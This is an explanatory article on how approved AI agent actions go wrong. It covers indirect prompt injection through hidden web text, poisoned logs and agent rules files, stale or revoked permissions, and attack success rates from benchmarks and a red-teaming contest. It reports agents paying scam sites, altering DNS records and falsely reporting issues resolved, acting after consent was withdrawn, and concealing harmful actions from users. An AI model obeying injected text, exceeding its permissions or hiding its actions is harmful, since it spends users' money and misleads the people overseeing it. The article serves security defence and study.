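# How an approved AI agent action can reach the wrong target: prompt injection, races, changed targets and stale permissions

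## What an approval is meant to guarantee

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools are outside software, such as a search engine, a calendar or a firm's payment system. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and supplies its arguments, and other software carries it out. Some calls cause a lasting change, called an effect, such as a payment, a sent message or an edited file. The particular object that a call changes is its target. Effects can be hard to undo, so many systems first require an approval, which is a decision by a person or a policy that the action may go ahead.

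A user who clicks "approve" is responding to a description on a screen, but the agent acts later, on a real account or file. If an agent pays a bill and someone complains, the natural defence is that the user authorised the payment by clicking "approve". That is often true, but it depends on several things besides the click.

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an assistant to pay a 600-euro invoice from a supplier the firm has used for years. The assistant finds the invoice in the firm's inbox, prepares the payment and asks for permission. The owner reads the request and approves it.

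### From the request to the payment

The owner's instruction gives a purpose but leaves out the account number, reference and date. The model fills these in from whatever it reads, and its output is still only text. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a request, the developer's application (or, for a few tools, Anthropic's own servers) runs the operation, and the result goes back to the model, which may then make another request. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, gives a sample call that consists of the name "get_weather" and the argument "New York". A payment call has the same form, with an amount and a payee instead of a city.

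The approval comes between the model's request and the software that runs it. OpenAI's developer guide says the model can still propose an action, but the software pauses the run until a person approves or rejects it. The Model Context Protocol recommends such a pause but doesn't require it. Applications "should" present confirmation prompts and show the user a call's inputs before sending it, whereas tool servers "must" validate inputs and implement access controls. An application could therefore follow the protocol and still send a payment that nobody approved.

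The owner can move the money with a bank login, but the model cannot. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the field by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), notes that the party that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. In the invoice case, the owner connected the assistant to the firm's account some months ago, and the bank issued a token, a string of characters that lets its holder make payments for the firm. The runtime, the software around the model that runs its calls, keeps this token. Once the owner approves, the runtime attaches the token to the payment and sends both to the bank.

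The bank then checks the token, and may have little else to check. Surapani and colleagues explain that ordinary token permissions cover things like "may send email" and do not record the task, the recipient or the chain of people and programs behind the request. In their example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday with a delegated limit of 1,500 dollars, and an agent proposes to charge 847. A limit on the token can partly cover the amount, but they found no standard mechanism that carries the user's delegation to the payment service, or that represents the narrowing from "book the cheapest flight" to "charge exactly 847 dollars". Likewise, the runtime's record of the owner's click on the invoice prompt does not reach the bank unless somebody has built a way to send it.

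Time passes between these steps. The model may read the invoice early in a long task and write the payment call much later. The run then waits for the owner, who may be away. Developers plan for long waits. OpenAI's documentation for its agent toolkit describes storing pending work in a database or queue and recreating it afterwards, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, documents an approval step that can wait for months or longer. After the owner approves, the call may wait in another queue. Even the bank takes some time, usually very little, between checking the token and changing the balance. The commit point is the last moment at which a system can still withhold the effect, and whatever made the payment acceptable on the owner's screen has to remain true until then.

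### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the defence "it was approved, so it is what the user authorised" looks like this:

1. The request came from the user's task and not from outside text.
2. The approval covers the exact operation that runs.
3. The target is still the same object, in the relevant state.
4. The permission is still in force.
5. Nothing changes between the last check and the effect.

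Therefore, the effect is what the user authorised.

First, the request itself may come from an attacker. For example, a stranger emails the firm, and the assistant treats a passage in the email as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The assistant then prepares a 600-euro payment to the stranger's account. The owner was expecting a 600-euro payment and approves it. Every later step may work correctly, with the bank receiving exactly the payment shown on the screen.

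"Authorised" is ambiguous here. The owner agreed to the action on the screen, and agreed to it as a way of paying the supplier. A system that compares the payment with the prompt can support only the claim that the owner agreed to the action on the screen. There is some truth in saying that the owner carelessly authorised this payment, but that defence relies on the larger claim that the owner agreed to it as a way of paying the supplier.

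Now suppose the request is honest and the prompt shows the right supplier, the right account and 600 euros. The call also contains an argument, not shown in the prompt, that makes the payment repeat every month. Nobody has changed anything since the user clicked to approve. The approval lacks an adequate binding, which is the recorded link between an approval and the exact operation, arguments and target it covers. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a simpler example in which a request would change ticket 99 in some service, but the only approval is for ticket 42. The approval is still in force and neither ticket has changed, but no one has approved the change to ticket 99.

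This happens in deployed software. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 advisories (vendor notices describing vulnerabilities) from three agent products, all for faults that the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what ran, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other 5, the approval stayed in effect after a change to something it depended on, such as a script or a policy. These counts don't measure how common either fault is, because the selection rules excluded several related kinds of bug, including forged approvals and effects that had no approval.

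The target can also change after approval. Suppose the call names the supplier, and the firm's address book converts that name into an account number when the payment runs. If a colleague edits the account number after the owner approves, the same call now pays a different account. The approval shouldn't lapse if the colleague corrects only the supplier's phone number, which is why the premise is limited to the *relevant* state. Somebody has to decide in advance which facts are relevant, and the software won't protect any they forget to list.

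Permission can end while nothing else changes. The owner approves the invoice on Monday for payment on Friday. On Wednesday the owner falls out with the supplier over faulty goods and withdraws the approval before it expires (revocation), but the call remains in the queue and runs. A check on the supplier's account would find nothing wrong. Santos-Grueiro describes the same pattern in a software release. An agent prepares a deployment and the owner revokes its only approval, but the files, the destination and the specification do not change. A test of whether the resource is still the same version passes, and the deployment goes ahead against the owner's policy.

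The last premise is needed because software can establish that the target is right and the permission is live only for the moment at which it checks. Suppose that on Friday the payment software checks again and finds the account correct and the approval in force. Just after that check, and just before the bank applies the payment, the owner withdraws the approval. This is a race, a fault in which something checked at one moment has changed by the moment of use. Checking again a little later shortens the gap. To close it, the check and the effect must be atomic, which means they happen in a single indivisible step during which nothing can change.

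### The confused deputy and complete mediation

Two ideas from older computer security lie behind these premises. The first comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates source code, to collect usage statistics, so it gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory, which also held the billing file. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file a user named, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information.

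The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the company added the licence. A ban on output to that directory would also have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, one from the user who ran it and one from its own licence, with no way to specify which to use. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone not entitled to it. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have none to give.

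The invoice assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. The owner's request supports one payment to one supplier, but the token permits payments in general, and the stranger's email lets the stranger use that authority. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks only for a summary of the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment, the agent passes the job to a second agent without the read-only limit, and a payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. They also note that, unlike in Hardy's case, the agent's decision procedure is probabilistic, the authority is spread over several parties, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email. The last difference makes any defence harder, because a language model takes in the owner's instruction and the stranger's email as one body of text, whereas Hardy's compiler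 had a separate slot for the file name the user typed.

The other idea is complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. It is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, the system needs a foolproof way to identify where each request came from, which is very close to the premise about outside text. Designers should also be sceptical of schemes that save effort by remembering the result of an earlier check, because remembered results have to change when authority changes. An approval is a remembered result of this sort. A standing approval such as "always allow", which also covers later actions of a stated kind, is remembered for longer.

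Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that immediate revocation has drawbacks. If an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off may be badly disruptive. Similarly, withdrawing an agent's approval to pay a single invoice is easy before the payment is sent, but harder when the agent has already sent half of a batch of forty payments.

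Checking every access does not ensure that the check uses the right authority, and using capabilities does not settle when a permission ends. Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's write to the billing file but allowed it because the check consulted the wrong authority. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that is accepted as incontestable proof of access when presented. A queue that held such a ticket on Friday would therefore pay the supplier regardless of what the owner had said on Wednesday, unless the designers had provided a way to cancel tickets. The Model Context Protocol's guidance applies this distinction to a small case, in which a server gives the model a text handle for something it stores, such as a shopping basket. The guidance calls the handle "a name, not a capability" and advises servers that authenticate their callers to check authorisation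 on every call.

### Wrong calls, wrong effects and missing permission

A model can generate a wrong call, a system can execute a wrong call, and a system can execute a right call without current permission. These three outcomes are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

A wrong call does no damage while it is only a proposal. The assistant might misread the invoice and propose paying 6,000 euros, and the owner might notice and refuse. Surapani and colleagues construct an example involving outside text. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, one calendar invitation contains a request for salary data, and the agent proposes to read the data and email it to an outside address. A checkpoint denies both calls because the user had delegated only reading a calendar, so it does not need to recognise the text as malicious.

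A wrong call has an effect only if the approval and every later check let it through. The rate at which a model writes bad calls can therefore be higher than the rate of bad payments, because people and software stop some of those calls. It can also be lower, because a call that was right when the model wrote it may be wrong when it runs, as when the colleague edited the address book.

A correct call made without current permission is the hardest of these to spot, because by most measures the task has succeeded. Friday's payment reaches the right supplier, in the right amount, two days after the owner withdrew consent. Santos-Grueiro tested whether an existing benchmark, τ-bench, would detect this. In three of its customer-service tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation), Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission immediately before the agent's first change to the records. GPT-5.6 Sol,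 Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B each made the unauthorised change in all three tasks. The benchmark's official scorer gave full credit every time, because it checks only the final state of the database.

There were only twelve runs, and the withdrawal came too late for the agents to react, so the result is stronger evidence of a problem with the scorer than with the models. In another condition, the withdrawal came when the agent first checked its permission status, and the reply included a notice of the withdrawal. Every model that received the notice did not make the change.

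## Injected instructions that choose an agent's action or target

The agents in Santos-Grueiro's test changed records without permission, but the customers had asked for those changes. The first premise can fail before any software checks a permission, when outside text determines the action or its target.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In the invoice task, the model reads a single body of text containing the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request, descriptions of the available tools and any emails the assistant has opened. The runtime can label these parts, but the model has to interpret the labels along with everything else, and nothing outside the model forces it to treat an email as information rather than instructions. A database, like Hardy's compiler, can take a command and a customer's name through separate inputs so that it never runs the name as a command,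 but language models have no dependable equivalent.

A model also can't ignore every instruction in what it reads. An invoice may include an instruction to quote a reference number with the payment, and a competent assistant should follow it. The model has to work out from context who wrote a passage and whether that person has the authority to direct the task. It often gets this right, but it relies on clues in the text, which an attacker who writes that text can fake.

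Earlier research had shown that a person typing into an application built on a language model could hijack the model's goal or extract its hidden instructions. Surapani and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with showing that an attacker does not need to use the application at all. The attacker only needs to control a web page, email or document that the model will later process, because the model may follow instructions in it as if the legitimate user had given them. Security researchers usually call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct injection, where a user types the instructions.

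Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injected instructions and found that about 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments and metadata. An agent's owner who opened one of these pages in a browser would not have seen the instructions.

Even a reliable label for a passage's immediate source would not show who wrote it. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes a demonstration by Tenet, an Israeli security company, in which a planted error report influenced a fix written by one AI system, and a second AI, a coding agent, then trusted the fix. The coding agent's immediate source was a trusted tool. Outside text can also arrive through the user's own channel. In a case Microsoft described in February 2026,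 a "summarise" button opened an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, and the assistant's memory afterwards listed a website as a trusted source. A label on that prompt would have named the user as its author. A later session can draw on the stored claim with no sign that an outsider put it there.

### What an injection can change

Sometimes an injected instruction causes an action that the agent would not otherwise have taken. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security firm Zscaler in early July 2026, describes live websites built for this purpose. One posed as documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text and search-engine metadata presented buying a three-dollar licence as the routine way to clear an error.

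Zscaler built a test agent with a web browser and a payment tool, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models with no real money at stake. Its instructions were to help developers with coding problems and included nothing about buying. The agent paid when it ran on four of the models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did not pay on the other 22, and those four are old by late 2026, so the test is poor evidence about the best current agents. The test does show that a real criminal's page, and not only a researcher's, can cause an agent asked for coding help to make a purchase.

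In other cases the user does want something done, and the injection determines which tool the agent uses. Tenet demonstrated this in August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. A firewall blocks a hostile web request and records it word for word in its log. The agent reads the log later, when a user asks it to review and fix errors, SC Media reported. It mistakes the attacker's text for a genuine finding and uses its access to the company's Cloudflare account to change the DNS records, which direct a domain's web traffic and email. It then reports the issue as resolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*.

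Churchill (2026), in *The firewall blocked the attack*, relies on reporting by the news site VentureBeat that one coding agent followed the planted instruction in nine of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they were independent, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to almost 100. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* notes that Tenet's business is protecting organisations from rogue agents, which gives it a reason to publicise striking results. The risk doesn't depend on Tenet's figures, though. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, separate work presented at the same conference, points out that attackers write much of what security logs contain, and that companies are connecting agents to those logs at every stage of their security work.

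The smallest change an injected instruction can make is to a single argument. For example, the agent makes the expected 600-euro payment but uses a stranger's account number. A monitor that looks for surprising actions would find very little unusual in that payment, but it could notice an agent that was asked to review logs and then changed a DNS record.

### Actions that run unasked and actions that a user approves

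Zscaler's test agent could pay without anyone's approval, so manipulating the model was enough to trigger a payment. A more cautious user might set a spending limit. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the scam sites' low prices, between one and five dollars, might be deliberate because they fall well within typical limits for agents. A spending limit is a standing approval for small purchases. If it restricts the amount but not the payee, it allows a three-dollar payment to a thief, even though it would be strange to say that the user authorised that payment.

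A July 2026 finding about Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, shows how much a single setting can matter. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found another browser extension could forge the click that starts one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks, which include reading the user's email. According to The Hacker News (2026), the forged task still led to an approval box in the default mode, but ran silently with "Act without asking" switched on. The attacker forged a click and wrote no instruction, so this is not strictly prompt injection, but the first premise still fails because the request did not come from the user.

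An agent may ask its owner to approve a payment to an account that it took from instructions in a stranger's email. If the owner approves the payment, it is unclear in what sense they approved sending it to that account.

The owner approved the payment shown on the screen, and the software did only what the owner approved. But the owner believed the account belonged to the supplier because the assistant said so, and the assistant had taken that claim from the attacker. The approval was therefore not independent evidence that the payee was correct. An approver can catch a wrong target only by knowing something that the agent's sources did not supply, such as the supplier's usual account number.

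Checking the source page may not help a person catch a malicious request. Zscaler found that the fake documentation page also showed the payment options to human visitors, so a developer who opened it to check the agent's request would have found information that seemed to confirm it.

One way to decide such cases is to ask whether the owner would still have approved the payment if the screen had shown that the account number came from an unknown sender. If the owner would have refused, the approval rested on a false belief that the attacker had planted, and it does not support the claim that the owner authorised this payment to settle the supplier's invoice. If the owner would have approved it anyway, it is much harder to argue that the injection, rather than the owner's carelessness, invalidated the approval. Usually nobody can tell what the owner would have done, because the screen left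 the information out. That omission is a fault in the screen, and it makes the click weaker evidence of what the owner wanted.

### Races, jailbreaks and misreadings

Unlike a race, an injection doesn't require anything to change between a check and the action that relies on it. If an email tells an assistant to pay a stranger, the account number can be the same when the assistant reads the email, when the owner approves the payment, and when the bank pays. Freezing every file and record at the moment of approval would prevent many races but not this payment. The two faults can occur together, as when someone rewrites a tool's description after the user has approved the tool.

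Google distinguishes prompt injection, where the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its rules. The wording can be similar, and Khodayari and colleagues found jailbreak-style language in 43 per cent of the injections they collected. Asking for approval does not stop a jailbreaker, who will confirm the forbidden request, but the victim of an injection has every reason to refuse if they can see what is wrong.

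A model can also pay the wrong account by mistake, by transposing two digits or picking the wrong one of two invoices. No instruction is involved, and there is no reason for the error to favour any particular account. An attacker can use an injection to direct the money to a chosen account, and can try again with different wording. Injections can also be unintentional. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* quotes a definition from the security organisation OWASP that includes these cases. For example, an old email might ask a human colleague to forward all invoices to a new accountant. If the assistant obeys it, this counts as an injection because outside text has acted as an instruction, even without an attack.

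A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still be misled by false statements. A forged invoice, for example, can give the wrong account number without instructing the model to do anything. The assistant reads it correctly and does what the owner asked, but the money goes to the forger, as in ordinary invoice fraud. Zscaler's fake documentation combined a false statement with an instruction. Its metadata contained the claim that the error required a licence, and its hidden text directed the agent to buy one. Which of the two led to the payment makes little difference to the first premise, because outside text determined the payment either way.

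### Documents the user told the agent to follow

Suppose a user says, "Follow the supplier's onboarding guide and set up payments." The guide contains instructions to add the supplier as a payee, use a certain account, and email last year's accounts to a certain address. The agent can't do this task if it ignores all instructions in documents, but if it obeys any document the user mentions, whoever wrote that document gets the user's full authority.

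The owner plainly gave the guide some authority. The sensible reading is that the agent may follow it on how to do what the owner asked for, but not for new purposes. That covers the payee and the account, but not emailing the firm's accounts. Some cases will be unclear, and the agent should ask about those. For example, the guide might require a registration certificate, which some suppliers do need. Even an instruction within these limits can be illegitimate, because the owner trusted the supplier and someone else may have edited the file.

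Coding agents often face this problem. Many read a file called AGENTS.md, in which a project's developers leave instructions for agents. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that agents had run malware because of a malicious file of this kind. A user wants the agent to follow the file if a colleague wrote it, but probably doesn't mean to let a stranger instruct the agent just by downloading the stranger's project. The file has the same name and location in both cases.

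Some outside instructions are also harmless. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research group of Palo Alto Networks, opens with a directive to AI agents not to follow the malicious examples printed below it. Users who ask an agent to summarise the report haven't asked Palo Alto Networks to instruct that agent, so under the usual definition, an agent that obeys the note has undergone a prompt injection, although a helpful one. It would be better for the agent to treat the note as information that the page contains hostile text, and to be careful because its user would want it to be.

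### Use by criminals in 2026

Harmless cases like that one make attacks difficult to count. In April 2026, Google published the results of scanning Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google first searched for familiar injection phrases, but most of the matches were harmless, and many came from articles about prompt injection. It therefore used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each passage and judge whether it was out of place on its page, then reviewed the results by hand.

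The remaining injections were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to repel AI crawlers. A few were designed to steal data or delete files, and these looked largely like experiments by individual site owners. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure is relative, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email.

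Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of one Common Crawl snapshot for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches, and validation confirmed 12,075 of them as injections. These came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. Searches through two other services brought the totals to 31,206 matches and 15,387 injections. In the Common Crawl data, website operators had placed about 80 per cent of the injections on their own sites, often to frustrate crawlers. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were attempts to extract data, and the study's classification has no category for payments.

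The total counts every match in an HTTP header (part of the technical information a server sends with a page) as a true injection, and 7,887 of the matches came from headers. This is reasonable because such phrases rarely get there by accident, but it means that many of the counted injections are notices to crawlers. Both studies also relied on known phrases, so they could miss an injection written to resemble ordinary documentation, as a competent attacker would write it.

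Security companies have found more deliberate crime, but they can rarely tell whether it works. Unit 42 found sites that attempted unauthorised payments, and a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make AI reviewers approve it. It knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed advertisement checker, and it graded attacks by the attacker's intent because it had little information about which techniques succeeded. Proofpoint reported in July 2026 that sellers on criminal forums were offering tools that generate injections for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with prices starting at about 150 dollars a month. It had not yet seen regular or large-scale use, and suggested that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works well.

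*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign very similar to the invoice example. On 22 October 2026, the firm Sublime Security observed fraudulent invoices for about 88,000 dollars, sent mostly to financial controllers. The visible message was a conventional fraud, with a fabricated reply chain and a discount about to expire. The emails also contained invisible text for any AI agent that read them. Adding this text takes the fraudster almost no effort, and the same email could then deceive an agent as well as a person.

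There is much less evidence of actual losses. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents with a summary labelled as AI-generated, attributes unauthorised payments and financial losses to the campaigns that Zscaler found. Zscaler itself did not report any such thefts. The models it tested made payments in a sandbox. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but the sums were larger than the site asked for and may have come from earlier scams.

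Counts from security research are larger than those from criminal attacks. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) reports 2,388 organisations exposed to planted error reports and more than 100 agents that acted on injected content. "Exposed" means that an attacker could target the organisation, not that one has stolen from it.

### Injection as an authorisation failure

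Surapani and colleagues argue that it is incomplete to treat prompt injection as a weakness of models, to be fixed by making them harder to fool. When injected text causes a payment, someone without the authority to make it has caused the agent to use someone else's authority, as in Hardy's story of the compiler. The harm depends on how much authority the agent could use and very little on how clever the text was. The same poisoned page might cause one agent to write a silly summary and another to empty an account, even if both are equally easy to fool. Surapani and colleagues add that even a perfect detector of hostile text would not establish whether the requested operation was authorised.

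On this view, the remedy is to put an independent check between outside text and any tool that can do damage. If permission to review a firewall log had not included permission to change DNS records, Tenet's injection would still have fooled the agent but would have had no effect.

A permission check can test whether a call is allowed, but not why the agent made it. Tenet calls this the "Authorized Intent Chain". In the planted error report attack, as Zerberos Blog explains it, the agent is permitted to read the report, run a command for the developer and use the developer's own access. Because every step is permitted, no control blocks the attack. The DNS case is also less clear than it first appears, because the user asked the agent to *fix* errors. If the company wants an agent that can repair its DNS records, its policy has to allow the same call that the attacker wants the agent to make.

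Surapani and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a call can pass every check on its form and still violate the purpose of the task, as when an email contains customer data from a different job. They propose recording where each value came from and applying stricter rules to values from untrusted sources. This would work well in the case of the three-dollar licence, where a web page supplied both the suggestion to pay and the payee.

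Checking where the account number came from works less well for the invoice, because the honest supplier's number also arrived by email. A rule that rejects payees taken from emails would block the payment the owner wants, but without it the agent could pay the stranger. Telling the two apart takes an independent record, such as the account the firm has been paying for years.

Zscaler's other test supports the same conclusion, although it measured models' judgement and involved no permission check. It used a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that described the site as authoritative. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

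Treating prompt injection as an authorisation failure is a sound way to limit the damage, because designers can restrict what an agent may do without relying on the model to resist malicious instructions. Within those restrictions, the choice of target still depends on the model's judgement, the user's judgement or a trusted record. There is no such record for a first payment to a new supplier, so someone has to check the account details by telephoning the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

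## How often injected instructions succeed and what limits them

Telephoning every new supplier takes time, and an owner may ask whether injections succeed often enough to justify it. Developers and security firms estimate this with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that make an agent do what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on the test, and the same model can score below 1 per cent in one and above 90 per cent in another.

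### What an attack success rate measures

Some tests count single attempts. If a tester plants 1,000 injections and the agent obeys two, the success rate is 0.2 per cent. Other tests give the attacker a number of attempts at each scenario, usually written as *k*, and count a success if at least one works. This second rate rises with *k*, so it means little without the value of *k*.

A fixed test replays stored attacks, while in an adaptive test a person or program revises the attack after seeing how models respond. The setting also matters, because an agent may be calling tools, writing code or clicking through a graphical interface. The model may run alone or with external safeguards. Anthropic, for example, uses probes that inspect tool output before the model acts on it, and its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

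Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested it on a fixed benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, built with the security firm Gray Swan. It published the results in the model's system card in July 2026. A single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3 per cent of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁵), about one and a half times the reported rate.

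Rounding could explain much of this gap. A true rate of 0.15 per cent would round up to 0.2 and give 2.2 per cent over 15 attempts. The rest is probably due to clustering, with attempts succeeding repeatedly in a few scenarios and never in most. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of success in two of every hundred scenarios, and no chance in the other 98. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.2 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is only about 1.6 per cent.

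Older results show the clustering more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate against Opus 4.5 of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, at least one in a set of a hundred would have succeeded 99 per cent of the time. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a graphical interface, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts worked, all in the same scenario.

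The average may therefore be a poor guide to the risk that most assistants face. It is far too low for an assistant whose daily work resembles the one weak scenario, and too high for one whose work resembles the other 13. The rate also applies only once the agent has encountered an attack. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections are rare on ordinary web pages, but attackers have more reason to target the inbox of a firm that pays invoices.

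### A public competition to fool agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, without being told the models' names.

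Each of the 41 scenarios had an ordinary task, a place where an outsider could plausibly write something, and a harmful action the attacker had to cause. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which tool call they needed. Real attackers seldom know this much, so the organisers treat the measured success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

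Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 per cent of attempts. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final results cover 37 of the scenarios, and participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of those and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, at 4.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for agents using graphical interfaces and 2.5 per cent for coding agents.

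These rates understate how often agents took unauthorised actions. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it, but a payment to a stranger is just as wrong if the agent mentions it afterwards. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action about 1 to 3 per cent of the time, and met the concealment criteria in only a quarter to a half of those cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16 per cent of the time. Participants sent only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, so the total also includes many trial runs, which lowers the rates.

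Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the others, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can beat the strongest model can therefore attack the weaker ones with little extra effort. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes of wording. The organisers think this reflects a weakness in how models in general learn to follow instructions, and they call for defences outside the model.

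### Changes during 2026

All 13 of those models are now old, and the best models have improved a great deal since. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding test. In a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1 per cent. These last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios, so the percentages are probably the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

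By July, Opus 5 with auto mode was withstanding every attack in 129 browser scenarios. This result is not directly comparable with the 78.6 per cent attack success rate from five months earlier. The browser test used different attacks, allowed 10 attempts at each scenario instead of 200, and had auto mode on.

The closest to a fair comparison between models is on the graphical interface without safeguards. Attacks there succeeded in 17.8 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.6, 7.1 per cent against the later Opus 4.8 and 0.54 per cent against Opus 5, about a thirtyfold drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in about 80 per cent of browser environments. In a different set of browser environments, they succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards in 11 of 129 (8.5 per cent).

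A near-perfect score can go out of date quickly, though. According to the same summary, attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in only 1 of 148 browser environments in April, but against its successor, Mythos 5, running without safeguards, in 71 of 129 in July. The models and environments differed, so these results don't show that Anthropic's models became easier to fool. The attacks may just have improved.

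Opus 5 is the best illustration, because Anthropic retested it in September for the *System Card* on Claude Fable 5.1. By then Gray Swan had enlarged its benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and had built a stronger version of Shade, a program that learns to attack coding agents. The table shows results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on.

| Test of Opus 5 | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
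|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | 0.2% of single attempts, 2.0% within 15 | – |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | 0.4% of single attempts, 4.8% within 15 | – |
| Coding, earlier attacker, July | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 (probes) |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 18.21%, 40 of 40 (probes) |
| Graphical interface, July | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25%, 1 of 14 (probes) |
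| Browser, July | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 129 (auto mode) |

Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test that favours the attacker far more than real life does. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. A criminal doesn't usually get to practise on the victim's own system, and repeated failures may alert someone, so the result does not mean a 91 per cent chance of losing money. But the July attacker had the same advantages and succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, so the main change was in the attacker's skill.

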